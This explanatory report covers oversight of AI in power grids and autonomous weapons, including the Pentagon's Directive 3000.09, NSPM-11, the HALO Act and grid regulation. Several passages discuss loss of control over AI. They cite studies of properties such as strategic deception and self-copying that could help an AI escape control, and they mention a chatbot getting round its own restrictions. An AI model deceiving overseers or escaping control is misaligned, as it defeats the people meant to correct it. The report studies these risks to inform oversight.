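# Oversight bodies for AI in critical infrastructure and military systems

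## What an oversight body is and which AI deployments it would cover

An oversight body is an organisation, separate from the people who build or operate a system, that reviews the system and can approve, refuse, investigate or advise on it. Such bodies have overseen nuclear power stations and airliners for decades. Fewer of them oversee artificial intelligence (AI), though it is now used in similar settings. According to *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a paper from the British technology industry body techUK, AI already helps to optimise operations, forecast demand and detect anomalies in the United Kingdom's energy, water and transport systems.

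In most of this work, mistakes are easy to correct. If a demand forecast is wrong, the operator buys some expensive electricity and corrects the forecast the next day. In a smaller group of uses, an error would do harm that is permanent or takes many years to undo. Putting a system into such a use is an irreversible deployment. Ordinary approval may be too quick for it, or not independent enough of the developer. The alternative is an extended review, which is longer, broader and more independent, and ends before anyone switches the system on.

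### What such a body does

An oversight body may set the rules that a system has to meet. It may approve or reject each system before use, and a rejection stops the project. It may monitor systems already running, through inspections or compulsory reports. It may investigate failures and publish the causes so that other operators can avoid them. It may also enforce the rules by fining an operator, suspending a system or withdrawing a licence. Few bodies do all five, and some combinations create conflicts of interest. Investigators who also wrote the rules, for instance, have a reason not to find fault with them.

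The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, combines several of these functions. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes how the agency's staff crash cars with test dummies inside, share the data with the public and prescribe national standards. The United States has no equivalent for AI. A small division of the Commerce Department assesses new AI models using details that leading companies voluntarily agreed to share, and it has stopped publishing its research. In November, DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026) reported on a bill to create an investigative board, which was proposed in Congress after a series of technology outages and has not become law.

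### Oversight is not control

Control means steering or stopping a system in operation, while oversight means checking whether the system and the people controlling it are fit for the task. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws a similar distinction after reviewing management research and AI policy, which often use the two words interchangeably. It treats control as part of engineering and daily operation, carried out before or during a system's use through measures such as programmed limits and shutdown procedures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance. Examples include auditing logs of past errors and attacking a system before release to find its weaknesses (red-teaming). Preventive oversight still depends on control, because finding a flaw doesn't prevent harm unless someone then changes the system.

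A human operator who watches a system on a screen is not an oversight body, even if the work counts as oversight. The operator works for the organisation that runs the system, sees one event at a time and has no say in whether the system should be in use at all. Manheim and Homewood treat the operator's work as a borderline case of oversight. They call it active oversight when someone watches in real time and steps in when needed, and a quality inspector on an automated production line can count either as part of the line or as a check on it, depending on where the managers draw the boundary. A reviewer has to examine the operator's role along with the software.

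That examination may well find problems, because an operator can only catch an error by understanding the system, noticing the failure and having time to act before the harm occurs. Manheim and Homewood see only "a veneer of human oversight" where the operator's job is to approve decisions the software has already made. People also tend to trust automated systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Labelling data is very different from running a control room, but the report also cites older findings from aviation and monitoring work, where users overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag and followed its bad advice. Sharma and Pursiainen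 (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, add that constant alerts can overwhelm operators in critical infrastructure when a quick response matters most.

Oversight after the event can repair harm only where somebody can reverse the action, as when a bank discovers a fraudulent payment in time to reverse it. Manheim and Homewood list irreversibility among the ways in which after-the-fact review fails, and they consider such review insufficient to prevent loss of control over AI systems. An investigation may prevent similar harm to other cities or crews, but it cannot undo the harm already done. Oversight of irreversible deployments therefore depends mostly on approval in advance.

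### How irreversible is irreversible?

Most harms fall somewhere between fully reversible and fully permanent. They differ in how long recovery takes, how much money it takes and who bears the loss. A household that loses power by mistake may have it back within the hour. If a large transformer burns out, the utility can buy another, but replacing it can take a year or more. A patient whose ventilator stops in the same outage suffers a loss that no payment can reverse, and had no part in the decision to install the AI software.

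The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, applies a scale of this kind to the federal government's automated decisions. It sorts systems into four levels and requires more senior approval for higher levels.

| Level | Impacts that decisions will often have | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | No set approver |
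| II | Likely reversible and short-term | No set approver |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Deputy Head (the department's top official) |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | Treasury Board (a committee of ministers) |

The directive covers administrative decisions about people, such as the refusal of a benefit, and not power grids or weapons. Its principle also applies to those systems, though its scoring may not suit them. In the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department answers 65 risk questions, and the total score determines the system's level. The questions on reversibility and duration are part of a block on impact, which carries 52 of the 169 available points. A system with the maximum score in that block and zero everywhere else would score about 31%, which puts it in Level II, where no senior official's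 approval is required. No real system would score that way, but a rule meant to catch irreversible deployments should probably make irreversibility sufficient on its own, whatever the other scores.

Another reason some writers treat irreversibility separately is that keeping an option open has a value of its own when a choice is irreversible and its results are uncertain. *Metis AI* (2026) traces this idea to the economists Arrow and Fisher.

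### Physical and civilisational harm

Deaths and destroyed grid equipment are physical harms. They happen at a particular place and time, and the rest of society survives to investigate them. Nuclear escalation, or a lasting loss of human control over AI, would be a civilisational harm. It could leave nobody unharmed to organise the recovery, and an oversight body has no past cases from which to estimate its likelihood.

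Automation has already contributed to physical harm. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software, which was not AI in the modern sense, acted on faulty sensor readings. Small faults have also grown into large blackouts without AI being involved. Sharma and Pursiainen expect AI to create new ways for such blackouts to start, because an error in one part of a tightly connected network can spread far beyond it. They base this on the structure of the networks and describe no blackout that an AI system caused.

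The civilisational harms are feared but have not happened. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Loss of control is harder to define, because people use the phrase for very different events. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), uses it only for systems operating outside anyone's control where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The Institute for Security and Technology, quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), includes in its definition an operator's inability to return the system to a previous safe state, which is closer to something an engineer could test. Under looser definitions, a chatbot that gets round one of its own restrictions would count.

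*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. Deviation is minor and easy to interrupt. Bounded loss of control causes severe damage that people can still stop, and strict loss of control is severe, permanent and worldwide. News reports about out-of-control AI agents multiplied during 2026, but strict loss of control has not happened.

Nobody can say with much confidence how likely loss of control is. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence and not a probability. None of the studies scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use, and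 the systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the finding is of little use for judging the newest ones. Uuk and colleagues also suspect that researchers may never be able to run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties responsibly. If they are right, an oversight body cannot expect conclusive evidence before it acts.

People could also lose control slowly, by handing over decisions until they can no longer follow what the software does or take it back. Uuk and colleagues left this route out of their assessment. There is a little evidence of its first steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided fell by about 6% after some months of working with AI. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a society that has fully delegated a skill to AI cannot recover it through policy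 alone if the AI later disappears. The clinical finding is far from showing that a whole society could lose a skill this way, and the model's prediction is untested.

### Two examples

An AI system in the control room of an electricity network might be able to disconnect customers and reroute power without an operator's approval. The argument for allowing this is speed. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation for balancing load within milliseconds and for halting a cascade, because people are too slow to do either, provided that the safeguards around the system are sound. For restoring and reconfiguring service, they want a human to approve each high-consequence action before it happens. This system does both jobs, and the line between them is not always clear. Cutting off a district to save the network is an emergency measure, but the choice of district also has serious consequences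 if one of them contains a hospital. Most of the system's errors would do little harm, but a few could destroy equipment or kill someone. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) offers a design principle that a reviewer could apply here, that no single opaque point of failure should be able to trigger irreversible harm. A separate, simpler device that blocks any command likely to overload a transformer would partly meet it.

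The other example is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. This is the usual meaning of "autonomous weapon system", and the US Department of Defense has its own categories for such weapons. A wrong choice of target cannot be undone, and the people killed may be foreign civilians with no voice in the state that approved the weapon. Manheim and Homewood point out that having a human in the loop does not prevent mistaken use. The grid operator can run its software in an advisory role for a year and compare the suggestions with what experienced staff did. A military cannot test a weapon against a real enemy this way, and secrecy limits who may see the test results. In a confrontation between nuclear-armed states, a misread target could also start an escalation that turns a physical harm into a civilisational one.

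### Five questions for any oversight body

Both examples, and any body that might review them, raise the same questions:

1. What triggers a review?
2. Who sits on the body?
3. What evidence does it see?
4. What can it order?
5. To whom does it answer?

A trigger for oversight has to cover the right systems and apply again when they change. Canadian departments, for example, must update their assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes. A trigger is also useless for a system that nobody has listed, which is one reason to take seriously techUK's request that the British government map where AI is in use in critical infrastructure and who is responsible for it. Choosing members who are both expert and independent is difficult, because the people who understand a system best have often built it or worked for the company that did.

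The evidence may take the form of a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case for a grid system that only advises operators therefore does not cover the same software once it can act alone. Manheim and Homewood hold that the developer or deployer should make the case, and that it should record, for each method of supervision, the risks addressed, the conditions under which the method works and the ways it can fail. Merely stating that a human is in the loop would not be enough. Someone then has to check the argument, and regulators short of staff often let the manufacturer's own employees carry out part of the checks, a practice known as delegation. This gives the regulator expertise it would otherwise lack, but it also creates a conflict of interest, because the employees work for the company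 seeking approval.

Oversight bodies range from those that cannot order anything to those that can order a complete halt. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) shows the weak end of this range. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's internal office for responsible AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts as of February 2026. A related working council had not met between late 2024 and August 2025, and still had no charter. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a restructuring. GAO still recommended action on staffing and a charter for the council, but it could not order either.

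Whom an oversight body answers to matters partly because of the risk of capture, in which an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees. This can happen without bribery or intent, because an overseer that depends on companies for information, recruits or political support may drift towards their view. Two former officials told Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that staff at the Commerce Department division that assesses AI models had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will politicise the division's decisions, which is a separate danger from capture, and mute findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the division more prominence and perhaps more money. Its allocation is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

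## How the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has had a special approval procedure for autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued Directive 3000.09. The directive was last revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It requires three senior officials to approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding, when forces receive them for operational use. This review is in addition to the Pentagon's ordinary approvals.

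The directive is an internal policy, not a law, so the Secretary of Defense can change it without a vote in Congress. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered him to update it.

### Which weapons need senior review

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated, even if an operator could override it. A semi-autonomous weapon may find targets, rank them and time the shot, but it attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

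The difference depends on how precisely the operator has chosen the targets. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a particular model of tank is not. If a crew identifies a column of tanks and fires a missile at it, the missile would be semi-autonomous. It would be autonomous if the crew sent it to find any tank of that model. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the directive came out, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 edition dropped the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change made little difference.

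Some systems fall outside the directive altogether, among them mines, unarmed vehicles and cyber capabilities. An autonomous program that attacked the controls of a power station could do lasting physical damage, and it would not need senior review. Of the weapons that the directive does cover, four kinds are exempt from the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
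- weapons that defend a base with people in it, or a crewed ship or vehicle, against sudden or mass attack, if an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment and not at people;
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, on the same two conditions;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

A gun on a crewed warship might detect incoming missiles and fire at them without waiting for an order, while a sailor watches and can stop it. The gun is autonomous because it selects and engages targets by itself, but it is exempt from review by the three senior officials because it defends a crewed ship, an operator supervises it and its targets are missiles. The navy should record that the gun is exempt before development and again before fielding. The gun then goes through ordinary acquisition, with testing and a legal review.

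By contrast, an armed drone that circles over a battlefield, searches for a certain model of tank and dives on any it finds would need senior review. It is autonomous because nobody picks the individual tank, and no exemption fits because it attacks instead of defending. The service that wants it must submit it for review before formal development, which begins at a decision point called Milestone B for a major programme and after the preliminary design review for others. Engineers will have done a good deal of work by then, but the Pentagon will not yet have spent most of the money.

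Exempting the ship's gun is reasonable because a missile may leave the crew only seconds to react, and a gun that shoots at missiles is less likely to kill a civilian than a drone hunting vehicles on land. But whether a weapon needs review depends on how it chooses its targets and how its owners intend to use it, not directly on how large or permanent the harm could be. A semi-autonomous missile with a large warhead is exempt, although a mistake with it could kill more people than a mistake with the drone.

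Whether a review happens also depends on the service that wants the weapon, because that service first judges whether an exemption applies. A working group of officials can advise it, but only on request. A service that wants a weapon quickly has a reason to find it exempt.

### What the officials check

Before development, a weapon under review needs approval from the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees purchasing, replaces the research under secretary. All three officials must approve at each stage, so any one of them can stop a weapon.

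| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | The system, training and doctrine have demonstrated it |
| Limits on an attack | The design keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets | No separate check |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes in use, data or surroundings |
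| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests cover realistic conditions, including enemy action, and show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate, and controls are easy to understand and to switch off |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI | Use of the AI will be consistent with those principles |
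| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

These are reasonable things to check, and having two stages lets officials ask for changes while the design is still flexible and later look at test results instead of promises. But the standards are loose. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without defining what is appropriate. It does not require a person to approve each target, since that requirement would rule out autonomous weapons by definition. A commander who decides when and where to launch the tank-hunting drone, knowing what it will look for, may be exercising enough judgment to satisfy the three officials.

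The U.S. Department of Defense glossary also defines "minimising" failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the aims of the mission. The officials must therefore weigh the risk of killing the wrong people against military usefulness, and the directive sets no numerical limit. Testing must match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so the officials can demand more evidence for a more dangerous weapon. An outsider could not easily tell whether they had done so, because the directive does not require them to publish their decisions or reasons.

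A working group helps the officials prepare. The 2023 edition added it, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Its members represent the three under secretaries, the Pentagon's general counsel, its chief AI officer, its operational test office and several parts of the Joint Staff. The group only advises, and its members must be federal employees or service members on active duty, so outside experts cannot join.

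#### When a weapon comes back

An approved weapon needs a new senior review if it changes so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This includes changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures. If the army wanted to send the tank-hunting drone after lorries in a city, it would have to submit the drone again before development and before fielding. Commanders in the field may not make such a change on their own.

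Software updates are harder to deal with. Suppose engineers retrain the drone's target-recognition software every month, and each new version differs only slightly from the last. Every update needs testing to check that it has not weakened a critical safety feature, but an update needs senior review only if it differs substantially from the version the officials approved. A series of small changes should therefore eventually require a new review. However, someone has to track the cumulative change, and people can disagree about when it counts as "substantially" different.

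#### The waiver

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the senior reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver may last. A waiver covers only the senior reviews, so the separate requirements to test a weapon and review its legality formally remain. But a weapon could still reach the battlefield without approval from anyone above the service that wanted it, except the Deputy Secretary who signed the waiver.

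#### The reviewers' independence

The three officials, the working group, the lawyers and the Deputy Secretary all answer to the Secretary of Defense, who heads the department seeking the weapon. If an oversight body must be separate from the people who build or operate a system, the senior review only partly qualifies. It does separate the decision from the individual service, which helps somewhat because an under secretary for policy has less at stake in a particular drone than the officers who have spent years on it.

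There are good arguments for keeping the review inside the Pentagon. The reviewers need secret information about the weapon and the enemy, they understand military operations, and they answer through the Secretary to an elected president. These arguments are strongest when the leadership wants careful reviews. When the Secretary wants weapons fielded faster, his subordinates have to apply a loosely worded standard to projects he favours, and no one outside the Pentagon has to approve their decisions.

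### The drive for faster approval

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed national security agencies to speed up their use of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews of the directive after that. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, calls for rigorous testing, and holds commanders responsible for their lawful use. It does not specify what should happen to the directive's senior review of autonomous weapons.

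Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. The Pentagon had not released it by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), and it is unclear whether it has issued one since. Until the Pentagon publishes a revised directive, which may already exist, outsiders cannot tell whether the senior review will survive in its 2023 form. IANS also relayed a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia had forced several safeguards out of a proposed United Nations framework on autonomous weapons, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. That report gives some idea of the administration's position on human review, though it concerns diplomacy rather than the directive.

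Yearly revision could help because a definition written in 2023 may fit newer systems badly, but it could also make it easier to remove a safeguard gradually. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the dangers of a hurried rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new text shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The Office of Senator Gallego listed further questions about attacks on friendly troops, the safety of civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether enemies might provoke an incident to make the United States lose its bases there.

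Other critics focus on the definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for tightening the existing ones instead of replacing them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and proposes treating the whole "kill chain" as a weapon system, meaning the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Under the current definitions, a weapon would still be semi-autonomous even if a program recommended hundreds of targets and an officer approved each in a few seconds. A broader definition would bring more software under review but would also give three busy officials many more systems to examine.

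#### Counter-drone weapons

A separate Pentagon memo speeds up approval of weapons that defend against drones. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprints the announcement as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Officials who approve these weapons must now treat delay as an operational risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials can give interim or conditional approval when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable.

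The memo makes denying a request harder than approving one. An official who denies a request must send written reasons to the task force that leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work, and if an official has not acted within 30 days, the applicant notifies the office of the Secretary. The announcement mentions no similar duty to explain an approval. Parts of the memo are still hard to object to, because a base under drone attack is in danger while its commander waits for paperwork, and a second review of an identical weapon may find nothing new.

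The memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged and does not authorise breaches of the law or of public safety. Many counter-drone weapons are probably exempt from senior review, like the ship's gun, if an operator supervises them and they defend a base. Legal and safety reviews are most of what remains for those weapons, and the memo shortens those reviews. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that in November Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of counter-drone guidance with the same aim.

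#### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September, Hegseth also announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new military headquarters for drones and robots. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quoted him as saying, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". A later memo set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a choice of commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

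The command is still only a plan. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it under existing law, but that the buying powers Hegseth described may need legislation. If Congress does not act, the article predicts, the Secretary can delegate powers he already has. The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted its own version, which would give a similar command a separate budget and the authority to run operational tests, so an organisation meant to field autonomous weapons quickly would also judge whether they work.

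The updated directive would also need to include the command. The 2023 edition applies to the whole department, but it makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for senior review. A new command that bought its own weapons would not be on that list. The gap is small, and whoever rewrites the directive could easily close it.

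### Checks from outside the chain of approval

The most recent outside evidence comes from the 14 October 2026 report in which the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found the Pentagon's responsible AI office short of staff. For the report, GAO also surveyed one official about each of 10 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the projects as weapons and tools for tasks such as identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects in development.

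GAO compared the projects with six principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Most of the officials said they had at least begun to follow the principles. However, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their system in the field, though a team that found none may not have looked for them.

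Ten projects are about 3% of the total. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, a result of four out of 10 would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 12% to 74% of all projects (a 95% confidence interval). Some projects were at an early stage, and officials were describing their own work. They had little reason to invent shortcomings, so their admissions are probably accurate, but the survey cannot show how common such problems are. The principles were also guidance rather than binding rules, as GAO's Alissa Czyz told the broadcaster.

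The survey covered several kinds of AI projects and did not test the senior review, but it is still relevant to that review. Before a system is fielded, the three officials must verify that its AI will follow the Pentagon's principles and that a monitoring regime is in place. An autonomous weapon whose managers did not know about the monitoring ought to fail that check. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations on staffing and responsibilities, though it had doubts about filling the vacant posts.

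#### The operational test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is a Pentagon official outside the chain of approval for autonomous weapons. The director's office sets standards for realistic testing, approves test plans for the largest programmes and evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards. The office is valuable because its staff did not design or request the weapons. It has a seat on the working group but no vote in the senior review.

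Hegseth cut the office's staff in 2025. The directive still requires rigorous and realistic tests, and the services can run many of them without the office. But fewer independent testers will be available to question the results, while the Pentagon plans to field more autonomous weapons. If Congress also gave the new command authority over its own operational tests, the three approving officials would rely more on evidence from the weapon's supporters.

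#### Congress and the waiver

*Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the U.S. Congress' defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, requires the Secretary to inform the defence committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The same section adds legal reviews to the reports that Congress already receives on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

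The Pentagon must notify the committees of a waiver but does not need their permission. Forces could use the weapon within the 30 days allowed for notice, and the committees cannot revoke the waiver by themselves. The duty applies only to waivers, so if a service decides that its weapon is exempt, the committees receive no notice under this section. The law also covers any successor to the directive, so renaming the directive would not end the duty. But a new directive that required senior review for fewer weapons would also require fewer waivers, and the committees would receive fewer notices.

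#### The HALO Act

A bill before the U.S. Senate, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), would write much of the directive into law. Senator Schiff introduced it on 8 June 2026, three days after Trump ordered the update. It keeps the two reviews and the same approving officials, and copies many of the directive's checks almost word for word. If the bill passed, the Pentagon could no longer remove those checks by itself.

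The bill is stricter than the directive in several places. It requires a designated commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control", while the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon would have to identify a commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed. That commander would be formally responsible but might still be unable to predict what the system will do.

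The bill would also narrow the exemptions. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon that has no mode intended for autonomous use, but the bill exempts it only if it is incapable of autonomous use. A weapon whose software can choose targets would therefore need review even if its manual prohibited using that function. The ship's gun would need review if its field of fire included a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure. On the open sea it would probably still be exempt, because the bill excludes defences against incoming missiles where there is no time for a human decision and no foreseeable risk of death or serious injury.

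The most important change for the tank-hunting drone is that an uncrewed weapon that loses contact with its operator could attack only targets, or types of target, that an authorised person had already selected. The drone could perhaps keep hunting the model of tank chosen before launch, but it could not switch to something else. Enemies often jam radio links, so a strict rule could make some drones useless just when troops need them. But a drone that makes its own choices when nobody can call it back is also the hardest kind to stop.

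The bill contains no waiver for urgent need. It would require the Pentagon to examine the autonomous and AI-enabled weapons already in use and stop using any it could not certify. This is not entirely consistent with another section, which would have the Secretary report twice a year on weapons that do not comply and justify keeping them in the field. The operational test office would gain a central record of failures and unintended behaviour, and Congress would receive regular reports on incidents, including civilian casualties. None of these provisions would give anyone outside the Pentagon a role in approving weapons.

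The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee on the day Schiff introduced it. It will lapse if it does not become law before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control the committees of both chambers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). That may improve the prospects of a new version, but the president could still veto it.

### Can a supplier restrict how the military uses its AI?

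A company that sells AI to the military can also try to limit its use through a contract or the product's design. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a firm from defence work, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

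The government's argument rests on the chain of command. Voters elect a president, who directs the military through civilian and military leaders, and commanders answer for what their forces do. Company executives have no such mandate. Soldiers who rely on a system could also die if its supplier switched it off during an operation. NSPM-11 therefore requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which a mission depends, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

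One argument for letting a supplier refuse is that the company that built a model may know better than any customer how it fails, and may conclude that the model is not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. The Pentagon's reviewers are all part of the Pentagon, so a supplier's refusal may be one of the few outside limits on a weapon before anyone uses it. A business is also normally free to decide what it sells and for what purpose.

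The government's argument is much stronger against a remote off-switch than against a refusal to sell. A company that declines a use before signing a contract endangers nobody in the field, and the military can look for another supplier. NSPM-11 makes that easier by requiring agencies to bring in advanced models from several companies. But this also means that a supplier's restriction offers little protection, because it binds one company's product, the company can drop it under commercial pressure, and a competitor can agree to do the work.

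The memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including those in which the company is only a subcontractor. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

The litigation was still ongoing in late October 2026. Anthropic had asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. A party normally makes this request after losing before a smaller panel of judges. A victory for Anthropic could remove the designation, but the Pentagon would not have to accept the company's restrictions.

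## Who oversees AI in power grids and other critical infrastructure

Unlike the Pentagon, which reviews its own weapons, power companies answer to outside regulators that can fine them. Those regulators wrote most of their rules before modern AI existed. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general requirement for an outside body to approve an AI system before a utility lets it control part of the grid.

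### What AI does in infrastructure today

On power grids, AI mostly forecasts, looks for faults and gives advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, explains how such software can give control-room staff recommendations when demand or generation changes suddenly. The staff still make the decision. A researcher at the Electric Power Research Institute told Utility Dive that utility executives who doubted AI five years ago now use it in new projects.

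*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) contains the most detailed public list of AI uses. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with eight other agencies, and the nine agencies come from seven countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical equipment. The list follows the usual division of an industrial site into levels, from the machinery up to the head office.

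| Level | Typical equipment | What AI does or could do there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Nothing directly, but their data can train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Spots anomalies, balances loads, keeps equipment in a known safe state |
| 2 | Control systems for one process | Detects early signs of a fault and alerts operators |
| 3 | Systems supervising a whole site | Predicts maintenance needs and recommends actions |
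| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Improves workflows and analyses data, sometimes with language models or AI agents |

Direct control appears at level 1, where some modern controllers run small pre-trained models. The list mixes existing uses with possible ones and names no operators, so it does not show how common direct control is. An operator may also acquire AI unintentionally, because some industrial devices now come with it built in. These devices may need an internet connection to use it.

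According to Sharma and Pursiainen, water systems use crawling robots and underwater vehicles to inspect structures that are dangerous or difficult for people to reach. A wrong reading may delay a repair, but the robots do not decide how much chlorine goes into the water. AI has more direct control in transport, where it drives autonomous road vehicles and navigates ships in real time, so its errors can directly cause a collision.

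### How the United States regulates its grid

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Several power lines in Ohio had touched overgrown trees and shut down. A software fault had also silenced the alarms in the local utility's control room, so for over an hour its operators did not realise how much of their network was failing. The industry's reliability rules were voluntary at the time. In 2005 Congress made such rules enforceable by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act.

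Two organisations share the work. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a non-profit company that relies on industry experts to write its standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is a government regulator with five commissioners. A standard goes through these steps:

1. A NERC committee authorises a project, and a team drawn mostly from the industry writes a draft.
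2. Utilities, generators, large customers and other groups comment and vote on the draft.
3. NERC's board adopts the standard and sends it to FERC.
4. FERC approves the standard or returns it for more work. It cannot rewrite the text itself.
5. Six regional bodies check whether companies comply and can propose fines, which NERC files with FERC for possible review.

The maximum fine was originally $1 million per violation per day and has since risen with inflation. FERC can also enforce the standards itself and order NERC to write one on a particular subject. In July 2026, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file rules for large data centres by 31 December 2026.

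The main strength of this model is that the people who write the standards know how a grid works. However, the companies that must follow a standard also vote on it, so they can weaken a draft before FERC sees it. FERC's power to order a standard partly remedies this. In the data-centre case, NERC had already planned to file by the same date, but FERC made the deadline compulsory because it wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable offered.

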